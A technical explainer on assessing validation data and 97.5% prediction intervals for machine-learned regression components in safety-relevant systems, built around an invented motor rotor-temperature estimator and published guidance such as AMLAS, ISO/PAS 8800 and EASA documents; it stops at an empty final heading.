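# Evaluating Data and Regression Models for Safety-Relevant Machine Learning: Validation Data and Prediction Intervals

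## The learned component, its data sets and the meaning of a 97.5% interval

Regression estimates a number from other data, such as a distance from a camera image, the remaining life of a bearing from its vibration, or the temperature of a hidden part from currents and speeds. In machine learning, a computer finds the rule that links input to output, called the model, by fitting it to recorded examples for which someone has measured the right answer. The model and the processing before and after it, such as filters on the sensor signals, form the learned component, which engineers build into a larger system. If another part of the system acts on the estimated number, an error can contribute to harm, so whoever is responsible for the system needs evidence about how large the errors get and how often.

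Much of that evidence comes from running the component on data with known true values, and from prediction intervals. A prediction interval is a range, computed for each input, that should contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 97.5%. Safety engineers use the term "validation data" differently from most machine-learning developers. "97.5%" also has three common readings, and the frequency of the dangerous error can differ by a factor of two between them.

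Suppose a neural network estimates the rotor temperature of an electric motor, and the control unit cuts the power when the estimate reaches 150 °C. If the rotor is at 156 °C but the network estimates 148 °C, the power stays on and the rotor keeps heating. An estimate of 156 °C for a rotor at 148 °C would cut the power too early, which reduces performance but does not harm the rotor. Underestimates are therefore the dangerous errors, and the error margin is the largest underestimate that the rest of the system can tolerate. This margin depends on the motor and its controls, not on the network.

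The invention is close to practice. Overheating can permanently demagnetise the magnets in a rotor. Kirchgässner, Wallscheid and Böcker (2020) explain in *Data-Driven Permanent Magnet Temperature Estimation in Synchronous Motors with Supervised Machine Learning* that direct methods of measuring magnet temperature, such as infrared sensing or thermocouples wired through slip rings, have not reached series production. *Parallelizable Complex Neural Dynamics Models for PMSM Temperature Estimation with Hardware Acceleration* (2025) still reports that the motor's complex structure and speed of rotation make it hard to fit sensors where they are needed. On a test bench, engineers can put sensors on the magnets and transmit the readings by radio. Motors in use have no such readings, so nobody can check how wrong an estimate was.

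A wrong estimate also may not lead to an accident, because other parts of the system may prevent it from causing a hazard. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) trace how a model failure can lead to a software failure, then a system failure, and finally a hazard in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, a University of York method for arguing that machine-learned components are safe.

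### Prediction error, and what an average hides

The prediction error is the true value minus the estimate, so in the rotor example the dangerous errors are positive. Developers usually summarize many errors in one figure. The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs. The mean squared error averages their squares, which gives large errors more weight. Neither is much use for detecting a rare large error. Suppose 999 of 1,000 estimates are off by 1 °C and one is 30 °C too low. The mean absolute error is 1.03 °C, which looks excellent, but the one bad estimate could still ruin the motor.

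Real estimators show the same pattern. In 2020 Kirchgässner and colleagues compared methods on 139 hours of recordings from a 50 kW motor on a test bench, and scored them on seven hours that they had kept out of the fitting. A year later Kirchgässner, Wallscheid and Böcker (2021), in *Thermal Neural Networks*, ran a similar comparison on 185 hours of data, this time for the temperatures of the magnets and three parts of the stator. Two pairs of results stand out:

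| Study | Estimator | Mean squared error (°C²) | Largest error (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchgässner and colleagues, 2020 | Support vector regression | 13.42 | 31.99 |
| Kirchgässner and colleagues, 2020 | Random forest | 16.26 | 10.9 |
| Kirchgässner and colleagues, 2021 | Convolutional neural network | 4.43 | 15.54 |
| Kirchgässner and colleagues, 2021 | Ordinary least squares | 4.47 | 9.85 |

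Support vector regression (which ignores errors below a set threshold while it fits) is more accurate on average than the random forest (which averages many decision trees), with a mean absolute error of 2.75 °C against 3.09 °C, but its worst error is almost three times as large. In the second pair, the neural network and a simple weighted sum of the inputs have practically equal average errors, but the neural network's worst error is more than 50% larger.

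The worst error is an unreliable statistic, though, because the 31.99 °C figure comes from just one of about 50,000 readings, taken twice a second for seven hours. A longer test could raise this maximum but not lower it. Because it is an absolute value, it also doesn't show whether the estimate was too high or too low. For a safety judgement, it is more useful to know how often the error in the dangerous direction exceeds a given size than to know the average or the maximum.

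Training is part of the cause. A learning algorithm normally minimises the average error over its examples. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that it tends to do this by sacrificing accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. A hot rotor may well be one of the rare cases. Developers can counter this by giving rare examples more weight. Kirchgässner and colleagues tried this in 2020, with weights that rose from 0.33 to 1 as the magnet temperature approached the highest in the data. This made errors at high temperatures vary less, but they called the effect subtle.

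### Four data sets and two meanings of "validation"

How far engineers can trust an error figure depends on which data it was calculated from. Training data are the examples used to fit the model. Tuning data are used to choose between versions of the model, which may differ in the number of layers or in when the fitting stops. Calibration data determine the width of the prediction intervals. They must be separate from the training data because a model's errors are usually smaller on the data it was trained on than on new data, so intervals based on training errors would be too narrow. According to the National Academies, calibration takes comparatively little data, provided those data resemble the data the component will receive in use as closely as possible. Engineers judge the finished component on validation data, which they don't use in any of the earlier steps.

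It is tempting to treat tuning as harmless, since the model's parameters never get fitted to the tuning data. The 2021 motor study gives some idea of the damage. Kirchgässner and colleagues divided their recordings into training data, a "validation set" that decided when to stop each fit, a "test set" that scored each fitted model once, and a "generalization set" that the automated search for the best design never touched. The search steered by the test scores, which made the test set a second helping of tuning data in all but name. The best design scored a mean squared error of 1.9 °C² in the search and 2.87 °C² on the generalization set, about half as much again. Some of the gap may come from harder recordings in the last set. But a safety claim built on 1.9 would have been too optimistic, whatever the reason. (Even the generalization set did not stay clean. The study went on to compare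 model sizes on it, and the small model that features in its abstract appears to come out of that comparison.)

The word "validation" has different meanings in machine learning and safety engineering. In machine learning, a validation set is usually tuning data. In safety engineering, validation means showing that a system is fit for its purpose, while verification means showing that it meets its specification. The data safety engineers would want for validation is called the test set in machine learning. A developer who reports good results "on the validation set" may therefore mean only that the chosen version performed better than the others on the tuning data.

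The term "validation" is used inconsistently even within one field. *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"*, a survey of 201 papers on deep learning for medical imaging, found that 118 used the word for tuning alone, 74 for testing alone and 9 for both. According to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, the US Food and Drug Administration says in its non-binding draft guidance for medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), that developers often use the word for data curation or model tuning, whereas the agency uses it for confirmation that a product consistently meets the requirements for its intended use. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) drew device makers' attention to the same passage.

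Other guidance documents avoid the clash by using different terms. Hawkins and colleagues group training and tuning data as "development data", let the developers check their own work on "internal test data", and reserve "verification data", hidden from the developers, for the final judgement. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), uses a single category of "test data" for testing, verification and validation. The name of a data set is therefore weak evidence of what matters, which is whether anybody made a choice about the component after looking at the data.

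### Confidence, prediction and tolerance intervals

A percentage alone does not show which kind of statistical interval is meant. A confidence interval is meant to contain a fixed quantity, such as a mean. A prediction interval is meant to contain the next single value. A tolerance interval is meant to contain a share of the whole population, so it needs two percentages, one for that share and one for the confidence that the interval contains it.

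Confidence, prediction and tolerance intervals calculated from the same data can differ widely. *Coverage Intervals* (Stoudt, Pintar and Possolo, 2021) gives an example with 16 measurements of the iron content of an ore powder, which have a mean of 67.10% and a standard deviation of 0.47. The paper's 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 66.85 to 67.35. Only 7 of the 16 measurements lie inside it, which is not an error, because the interval is for the mean and not for individual measurements. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, the usual formulas give a 95% prediction interval for a seventeenth measurement of about 66.1 to 68.1. A tolerance interval that contains at least 95% of all such measurements, with 95% confidence, runs from about 65.7 to 68.5.

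The tolerance interval is the widest because it allows for an unrepresentative sample. The 95% of a prediction interval is an average over many repetitions of drawing both a sample and the next value, so the interval computed from any one sample might cover 90% of future values or 98% of them. A tolerance interval limits the chance that this coverage falls below a chosen level.

More data do not close the gap between a confidence interval for the mean and a prediction interval for the next observation, because knowing the mean almost perfectly does little to narrow the range of the next value. Luko and Neubauer (2011), in *Statistical Intervals*, give an example with 22 observations, a mean of 13.71 and a standard deviation of 3.55. The confidence interval reaches 1.57 either side of the mean, and their formula gives a prediction interval for the 23rd observation of about 7.55 either side.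 With a hundred times as many observations and the same mean and standard deviation, the confidence interval would shrink to about 0.15 either side, but the prediction interval only to 6.96.

For the invented motor, a confidence interval could show that the average error is within 0.1 °C of zero even if the rotor is currently 10 °C hotter than estimated. In *Benchmarking Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification Methodologies for Predicting Turbine Gas Temperature Degradation*, Barry-Straume, Son and colleagues (2026) choose prediction intervals for the gas temperature in aircraft engines for the same reason. They argue that an operator needs to know what temperature is likely to occur, and that bounds on the mean are of little practical use. They prefer confidence intervals for long-term planning based on average wear. That seems reasonable for stocking spare parts across a fleet, but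 less so for deciding whether one engine is safe to fly.

A prediction interval has to allow for two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the quantity itself or in its measurement. For example, two rotors with identical currents, speeds and coolant temperatures can still differ by a degree or two, and more data of the same kind will not remove the difference. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, because there are too few examples, the model is unsuitable, or the training data do not contain the relevant conditions. More or better data can reduce it. The National Academies suggest plotting error against the amount of training data; if the error is still falling, more data will help. In the 2020 motor study, Kirchgässner and colleagues found that the better methods gained little beyond about 70 hours of data. This is reassuring only for that motor on that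 bench, and they left open how well such models carry over even to other motors from the same manufacturer.

### Three readings of "97.5%"

Suppose the errors in the invented example follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 4 °C. A two-sided 97.5% interval leaves out 1.25% of the errors at each end and extends 2.24 standard deviations either way, or about 9.0 °C. A one-sided 97.5% bound leaves out 2.5%, all on the dangerous side. It lies 1.96 standard deviations above the mean, at 7.8 °C, and there is no lower limit. In the third reading, which causes the most confusion, the 97.5th percentile is the upper end of a central 95% interval, with 2.5% of the errors above the interval and 2.5% below it.

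| Reading | Limits on the error | All errors outside | Underestimates beyond the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided 97.5% interval | −9.0 to +9.0 °C | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| One-sided 97.5% bound | at most +7.8 °C | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Central 95% interval, ending at the 97.5th percentile | −7.8 to +7.8 °C | 5% | 2.5% |

The iron measurements are an example of the third reading. Stoudt and colleagues use a multiplier of 2.131, the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution (used in place of the normal distribution for small samples), and the result is a 95% interval. Someone who finds "0.975" in a piece of software and reports a 97.5% interval is therefore claiming a miss rate of 2.5% for an interval whose nominal miss rate is 5%.

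In the invented motor, the difference can determine whether the predicted range includes temperatures above the 150 °C limit. For an estimate of 142 °C, the two-sided interval runs from 133.0 to 151.0 °C, which crosses the limit, while the one-sided bound is 149.8 °C, just below it. The remaining percentages are also not small in absolute terms. At two estimates a second, 2.5% is 180 an hour and 1.25% is 90, probably in runs rather than singly, because a rotor changes temperature slowly.

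All these figures assume a normal distribution, and the motor data are a reason to be cautious about that assumption. The support vector regression of 2020 had a root-mean-square error of about 3.7 °C (the square root of 13.42), close to the 4 °C in the invented example. Its worst error was 32 °C, nearly nine times as large. An error of that size occurred within seven hours, although it would practically never happen under a normal distribution with mean zero and the same spread.

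## What the validation data must contain

A test reveals a large error only if its data include the conditions that cause it. If an estimator goes wrong when a hot motor restarts, a test in which the motor always starts cold will miss the error. Safety engineers therefore identify the hazard first and then decide what data they need, instead of recording whatever is convenient and judging the data by the number of hours recorded.

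### From the hazard to a requirement

In the invented motor, the hazard is that the magnets overheat while the power stays on. Suppose the magnets are safe up to 160 °C and the control unit cuts the power when the estimated temperature reaches 150 °C. This leaves an error margin of 10 °C, so the component must not underestimate the temperature of a hot rotor by more than that. The same error at 60 °C does no harm. The tolerable frequency of larger errors depends on the motor's other protections, so it has to come from the safety analysis of the whole system.

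A published example goes through the same steps for a component that detects stop signs in camera images. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, wrote it for the British standards body BSI, to illustrate an international specification on AI safety in road vehicles. The analysis starts with the number of stop signs a vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing by the number of signs it will pass gives the tolerable probability of missing any one of them. The camera films each sign many times, so the frame rate and the decision logic determine how many frames need a correct detection. Top speed and worst-case braking determine how far away the sign may be. Three requirements follow:

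- The component detects stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres.
- It reports a stop sign where there is none in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The second requirement is garbled in the BSI document, which says the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". The plain version comes from *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same example.

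Frames are an awkward unit for a safety requirement. A detector could meet the 95% figure by missing an occasional frame of every sign, which is probably harmless, or by missing one sign in twenty completely. Paterson and Hawkins's wording, "any stop sign", suggests that the limit applies to each sign separately, and testing that requires many different signs rather than many frames. Similarly, in the rotor example, if 2.5% of readings are misses, they could be scattered across all drives or include every reading from one drive in forty.

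Hawkins then turns the three requirements into one that developers can compute, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector misses signs, reports signs that aren't there or draws its boxes in the wrong place. Engineers still have to show that 0.90 is enough to satisfy all three requirements, because a good result on one can hide a poor result on another. This is easier for a temperature estimator, since its errors and its error margin are both in degrees.

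### From the requirement to the data

The next step is to list the factors in the operating domain that could affect the output. For the stop-sign detector these are rain, fog and glare angle, with four levels each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, with three levels each. The score of 0.90 has to hold across all of them.

Factors such as coolant temperature have no natural levels, so engineers have to choose some and justify their choice. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a neural network that predicts stopping distance and is safe at all but three of the evenly spaced values in a test. The testers then need more data around those three values to find where the unsafe regions begin and end. The test would miss an unsafe region that falls entirely between two test values.

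The AMLAS method sorts the resulting data requirements under four properties. Relevance is how well the data match the intended operating domain. Completeness is how far they cover the listed factors and their combinations. Accuracy concerns the measurements and labels, and balance concerns how many examples there are of each kind. The stop-sign case has at least one requirement for each property, and a check to go with it:

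| Property | Requirement | Check and remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images resemble those from the vehicle's own camera | Compare the two cameras' performance and resolution |
| Relevance | Only signs found on UK roads | Search the German images for other signs and remove them |
| Completeness | Every viable combination of the six factors | Count images by factor; add synthetic images where heavy rain is short |
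| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Train the labellers; recheck a random sample |
| Balance | Equally many images of each sign | Count them; merge rare wildlife signs and drop surplus speed-limit signs |

Some of these checks are weaker than they look because they count images by single factors, which cannot detect missing combinations. The data set has about 52,000 images in 43 classes, or some 1,200 per class, and the six factors have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Even if a third of these were impossible, each class would have on average only about one image per combination, before any are set aside for testing. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems will never have complete data, but they require the developers to identify what is missing and justify it.

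The relevance check also has a gap, because removing German signs that the UK does not use does not add the British signs that Germany does not have. Signs also usually stand on the right of the road in Germany and on the left in the UK, which could affect a component that has to locate them.

For accuracy, AMLAS cites a study of retinal images in which the same model's errors fell by 30% after specialists began settling their disagreements about the correct labels instead of taking a majority vote. A data set can seem balanced if the engineers count the wrong thing. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for predicting acute kidney failure in which 93.6% of the training data came from men. A regression data set has no classes to count, so the rotor engineers would count runs by temperature band and operating condition. A recording of ordinary driving may contain hours at 80 °C and only a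 few minutes at 145 °C.

AMLAS also requires a log of how the developers collected, processed and supplemented the data, including any use of equipment that differs from the final product. Deletions are particularly important to log, because someone who removes a recording with implausible-looking temperatures may be removing a real case of overheating.

### Data for the final judgement

AMLAS has stricter rules for its verification data. These data stay hidden from the developers, who could otherwise train the model to handle specific examples without fixing the general weakness behind them. The people who collect the data should look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and for a more critical component they may need to belong to a different team or organisation. In the stop-sign case, a separate group adds images at the extremes of each factor and combinations that human drivers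 find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

Under AMLAS in 2021, all the data sets were supposed to meet the data requirements, including those on balance and completeness. Paterson and colleagues now say that verification data must be accurate and relevant but need not be balanced or complete, and will tend to over-represent difficult cases. This makes sense for finding faults, but it makes the overall failure rate hard to interpret. Suppose a rotor estimator misses in 10% of hot restarts and 1% of other runs. If hot restarts make up half the test runs but only 2% of real drives, the miss rate is 5.5% in testing and about 1.2% in use.

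Validation data for a 97.5% interval need two parts, with results reported separately for each. A challenge set concentrates on difficult conditions. A profile set follows the operational profile, so the interval's miss rate on this set can be used to estimate its miss rate in use.

The size of the profile set depends on the claim. ISO/IEC TR 5469, available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), derives the amount of test data from the target failure rate and the required confidence. In the simplest case, where n independent runs contain no miss, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p if (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05. This takes 119 runs for p = 2.5% and 2,995 for p = 0.1%. Thousands of readings from one drive can't replace independent runs, because neighbouring readings are nearly the same.

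### When the "true" temperature is wrong

All of this assumes that the reference values are right. On a test bench the "true" rotor temperature is itself a sensor reading, and its error goes straight into the result:

measured error = true error + sensor error

The sensor error here is the reading minus the real temperature. If the sensor reads 2 °C low, a real underestimate of 10 °C appears as 8 °C, and the component looks safer than it is. If the sensor reads 2 °C high, the same underestimate appears as 12 °C.

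The problem is harder to detect when the same sensor supplied the training data, because the network learns to reproduce the sensor's low readings. In the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 4 °C and a one-sided 97.5% bound of 7.8 °C, the measured errors would still centre on zero, and 2.5% of them would exceed the bound. The real errors would centre on +2 °C, so about 7.2% would exceed it. Collecting more data from that sensor would not reveal the difference.

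Random scatter has the opposite effect and makes the component look worse than it is, which is wasteful but safe. If the sensor error has a standard deviation of 2 °C and is unrelated to the network's own errors, the variances add. A measured standard deviation of 4 °C then means that the network's own errors have a standard deviation of √(16 − 4), or about 3.5 °C.

A slow sensor causes a third kind of error. If its time constant is 10 seconds, it reads about 2 °C low while the rotor heats steadily at 0.2 °C per second, and about 2 °C high while the rotor cools at the same rate. These errors can nearly cancel over a whole drive, and a calibration at constant temperature would not detect them. But the readings are too low when the rotor is heating towards its limit.

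A data sheet tolerance of "±2 °C" usually does not show which of these errors to expect. Engineers need to calibrate the reference sensor against a better one over the full temperature range and during fast heating. They should then assume that any offset they cannot rule out is in the dangerous direction and deduct it from the error margin. A second sensor of a different type, or in a different place, helps to reveal drift.

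### Simulated data

Some conditions are too dangerous or too expensive to record. For example, testing a coolant pump failure at full torque can destroy the motor. A simulation can supply such cases, and it removes the sensor problem, since the simulated motor's temperature is known exactly. But that motor may heat up differently from a real one.

The stop-sign case shows how easily this step becomes too lenient. The data team uses simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare, then inspects a random sample of the images. Inspection can establish that the rain looks real to a person, but only a comparison with real rainy images can show whether the detector makes the same mistakes in artificial rain as in real rain.

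The fog result has a similar limitation. Hawkins reports that the chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5, but Paterson and colleagues call what appears to be the same graph illustrative. They add that the result supports the robustness requirement only if 0.5 exceeds the fog expected in normal operation. Haze levels therefore have to correspond to something measurable on a road, such as visibility in metres.

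TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, lists four things to establish about a simulator: it suits the test's purpose, it can reveal the faults in question, its code and calculations are correct, and it reproduces real measurements. For the motor, engineers could run the same load on the bench and in the simulator, in conditions the bench can safely reach. They should compare the two temperature curves and also the component's errors on each. If the component's output is 6 °C too low on the real recording and 2 °C too low on the simulated one, the simulator leaves out something important, even if the two curves look similar.

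A good match supports the simulator only under the conditions compared. A pump failure at full torque may lie well outside them, and the engineers then need a physical argument that the simulator is still accurate there. If the developers also used the simulator to produce training data, a good validation result may mean only that the network has learned the simulator's behavior.

Simulated runs also don't belong in the overall miss rate, because testers can choose how many to run. A thousand easy simulated drives would lower the rate without making the motor any safer.

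### What the rules require in 2026

The two documents closest to this approach are voluntary. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the road-vehicle specification behind the stop-sign case, developers define a life cycle for their data sets and analyse them for gaps that could violate a safety requirement. They must specify a countermeasure for each gap and be able to trace every data requirement to a safety requirement. ISO published it in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", a provisional document with a limited life.

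TR 5469 covers all industries and offers guidance without binding requirements. Its four questions about the data are whether every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis has data, whether the test data cover the reasonable variations of each situation that causes a risk, whether the test data are numerous and diverse enough, and whether the results stay stable when the inputs vary slightly. ISO and IEC are preparing TS 22440, a series of technical specifications on the same subject. The part with worked examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

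The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference of aviation authorities in September that it wants evidence of controls on data collection, selection, labelling, quality and representativeness. Its two latest texts are both proposals. It published detailed specifications on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025 and, on 3 June 2026, the third issue of its AI guidance, which was open for comments for ten weeks. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the agency planned a second rule proposal for 2026 to add the general specifications to the rules for each area of aviation.

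Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, points out that EASA bases data management on the operating domain and specifies some properties for it, but offers no format or method for defining one. Applicants therefore also have to choose a format and method themselves.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act is the only one of these texts that is already law, although its duties do not apply yet. For high-risk systems, it requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must also document where the data came from, look for biases that could affect health or safety, and identify gaps. (The Act uses "validation data" for tuning data and calls the data for the final judgement "testing data".)

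An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Article 10 applies to aircraft and cars only indirectly, through their own sector rules, and EASA's proposal of November 2025 is part of that process.

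### A data specification for the rotor example

The following specification, like the motor, is invented. It includes restarts because a parked car draws no motor current, so after a short stop the network's inputs contain little information about how hot the rotor still is. Every run first heats the rotor above 130 °C, because a run that stays cool cannot test the requirement.

| Item | Specification |
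|---|---|
| Hazard | Magnets exceed 160 °C while the power is on |
| Requirement on the component | With the rotor above 130 °C, at most 2.5% of runs contain an underestimate of more than 10 °C |
| Operating domain | One motor type in passenger cars; coolant from −20 to 65 °C; all permitted speeds and torques |
| Influencing factors and values | Coolant temperature (−20, 20, 65 °C); coolant flow (normal, reduced); speed and torque (low, medium, high for each); history (continuous running, restart after ten minutes) |
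| Combinations | 96: all 108, minus the 12 with high speed and high torque, which the motor cannot deliver |
| Challenge set | Two runs per combination, on different motors: 192 runs |
| Profile set | At least 119 independent runs, with conditions in the proportions expected in use |
| Motors | At least ten, some of them aged; none supplied training, tuning or calibration data |
| Reference temperature | Within 1 °C of the real value, also during the fastest heating; measured underestimates above 9 °C therefore count as misses |
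| Simulated data | Coolant-pump failure at high torque only, after comparison with bench runs; separate results |
| Independence | A separate team collects the data; developers see neither recordings nor results until the component is final |
| Records | Motor and sensor serial numbers, calibration dates, software versions, filter settings, and every excluded recording with the reason |

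## Checking that the data represent operation and are independent

The rotor specification has both a challenge set and a profile set because validation data serve two purposes that conflict: finding faults under rare dangerous conditions, and estimating how often misses occur in use. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a two-year project called MLEAP, describes this trade-off as necessary. (Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis wrote it for the agency, and the opinions in it are theirs.)

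In the earlier example of the invented motor, hot restarts make up 2% of drives, and one in ten of them contains a miss. A random sample of 300 drives therefore has only about six hot restarts. There is a 53% chance (0.9⁶) that none of the six contains a miss, in which case the engineers see no sign of the problem.

### Weighting the results by condition

The way out is to choose the number of runs for each condition separately, and afterwards weight the results by how often each condition occurs in use. For K conditions, the estimated miss rate in use is

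p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

where w₁ is the first condition's share of operation, p₁ is the miss rate measured under it, and the shares add up to 1. With invented results for 300 runs:

| Condition | Share of drives in use | Test runs | Runs with a miss | Miss rate | Share × miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot restart | 2% | 100 | 10 | 10% | 0.20% |
| Reduced coolant flow | 8% | 100 | 3 | 3% | 0.24% |
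| Normal running | 90% | 100 | 1 | 1% | 0.90% |
| Total | 100% | 300 | 14 | 4.7% | 1.34% |

The unweighted 4.7% describes only the test. The estimate for use is 1.34%, and the engineers also have ten failed hot restarts they can investigate. If a delivery company buys the same car, and 10% of its drives are hot restarts and 82% are normal running, the same 300 runs give an estimate of 2.06%.

This makes the estimate less precise. Two thirds of the 1.34% comes from a single miss in normal running. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically lies from the true rate, is about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for 300 drives drawn at random. More runs under normal conditions would reduce it.

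Weighting also can't account for a condition that occurs in use but has no test runs, because there is no miss rate to weight. The runs within each condition must be typical of that condition. If the testers fill "hot restart" with the worst restarts they can devise, as they should in a challenge set, multiplying the resulting miss rate by 2% doesn't produce an estimate for ordinary hot restarts.

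### Counting conditions and pairs of conditions

The simplest check on the data is to divide each factor into ranges and count the runs in every combination. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, German Aerospace Center, 2026) does this for a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It uses 100 ranges of relative altitude, 32 of vertical speed and 60 of time to the closest approach, so these three factors alone give 192,000 combinations. Removing combinations that are physically impossible or harmless shrinks the space by about 60%. The method then lists every remaining combination without data, so that engineers can build scenarios for it.

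This method counts a combination as covered once it has a single data point. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that covering a combination is only a precondition for finding a fault there. If the miss rate for a combination is 10%, a single run has a 90% chance of showing no miss. The method also doesn't account for how often each combination occurs, so covering every combination doesn't measure average performance.

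Full grids soon become too large to fill. An easier target is to cover every pair of values, and Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* that EASA's guidance anticipates pairwise coverage. The rotor specification permits 96 combinations of its five factors but only 66 pairs of values, and ten well-chosen runs can include all 66 pairs. But coolant temperature, coolant flow and history have twelve combinations between them, so ten runs must miss at least two. A test with complete pairwise coverage could therefore miss a failure that needs hot coolant, reduced flow and a restart together.

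### Measuring the distance between test and use

Engineers compare the distribution of the test data with a target distribution to check whether the proportions are right, because counts show only where data exist. They traditionally use the chi-squared test, which adds up the differences between the actual and expected counts in each range, or bin, and rejects the match if the sum is larger than chance would produce.

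With large data sets the test is nearly useless, because its statistic grows with the number of rows. Stefani and colleagues applied it to 1.97 million rows from simulated aircraft encounters, and it rejected even the time to closest approach, whose distribution almost exactly matched the intended one. They also describe an earlier case from EASA and Collins Aerospace, involving a component that predicts remaining useful life, in which the test could reject data that visibly matched the target.

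They replaced it with two measures of how large the difference is. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x)/Q(x))

where P(x) is the target share of bin x and Q(x) its share in the test data. It is zero for a perfect match, and they rate values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure. The other is Cramér's V, which they define as √(χ²/n), where χ² is the chi-squared statistic and n the number of rows. Here they rate values below 0.1 as excellent and 0.4 or more as a failure. EASA sets no limits for either, so these are the researchers' own rules of thumb.

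| Quantity | Bins with data | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to closest approach (vertical system) | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| Relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.04 | 0.17 |
| Bearing of the other aircraft | 99.41% | 1.12 | 0.28 |
| Relative heading | 95.29% | 1.16 | 0.56 |

Bearing is the clearest case of data that cover nearly the whole range but in the wrong proportions. For altitude, most of the data lie within 500 feet of the aircraft's own height, whereas the target spreads out to about 2,800 feet. But the target was an assumption based on expert judgement, and Stefani and colleagues say that realistic encounters concentrate at small differences in altitude. The poor score may therefore be due more to a bad target than to bad data.

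The V column doesn't seem to follow the paper's formula. With at most 1.97 million rows, a V of 0.0013 would mean a χ² of about 3 at most. No test over 100 bins would reject at that value, yet the paper reports a rejection for every number of bins it tried. The figures make more sense if the calculation also divided χ² by its 99 degrees of freedom, as a remark in the paper's discussion suggests. Without that division, V for altitude would be about 1.7, a clear failure, rather than 0.17, which is rated "good".

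The divergence becomes infinite if a bin that should contain data is empty, so the researchers gave empty bins a minimum share, or floor, of one in a million. With natural logarithms, one empty bin that should hold 1% of the data adds 0.09 to the divergence, which alone is enough to lose the "excellent" rating. With a floor of one in ten thousand, the bin would add half as much. Reports of a divergence should therefore state the bins and the floor.

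All these figures describe one quantity at a time. A rotor data set could have the right share of hot coolant and the right share of restarts but no restarts in hot coolant. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) compares whole combinations of conditions. Its example has five factors with two levels each (weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed), which makes 32 categories. One of its measures is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the categories' shares in the data and in operation. At a distance of 0.05, no group of conditions differs in probability by more than five percentage points. This check is meant for the profile set. The distance of 0.57 in the 300-run example above is not a defect, because the testers chose those proportions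 on purpose and the weights correct for them.

Nobody knows the true shares in use, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give the distance as an interval. They combine the observed counts with a range of plausible prior assumptions and calculate the distance across that range. Suppose, for example, that a log of 50 drives contains one hot restart. The engineers' prior guess for the share is anywhere from 1% to 20%, and they give it the weight of ten drives. The estimated share then lies between (0.1 + 1)/60 and (2 + 1)/60, or 1.8% to 5%. With ten restarts in 500 drives, the range narrows to between 2.0% and 2.4%. The weights in the weighted miss rate should also be given as ranges, because single values make the rate look more certain than it is.

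### Training a classifier to find differences

Engineers can also compare the data without bins by training a classifier to tell from the inputs whether a data point comes from the validation data or from vehicles in use. They then test it on drives not used for training. If the two groups are the same size and the classifier is right only about half the time, it has found no difference between them. If it is right 90% of the time, the two sources differ, and engineers can look for the difference in the inputs it relies on. Because the classifier uses all inputs together, it can detect a combination missing from the validation data, such as restarts with hot coolant.

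A difference that the classifier finds may be harmless. For example, test-bench recordings might have slightly less electrical noise, which is enough for the classifier to identify them but does not affect the temperature estimate. Conversely, a score near 50% might only mean that the classifier is weak or has too few examples.

Vehicles in use don't measure the motor's rotor temperature, so the classifier can compare only the inputs. If a worn cooling channel makes rotors run 8 °C hotter at the same currents and speeds, the inputs look the same as before and the classifier scores 50%, even though the temperature estimates are wrong.

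### Factors that nobody recorded

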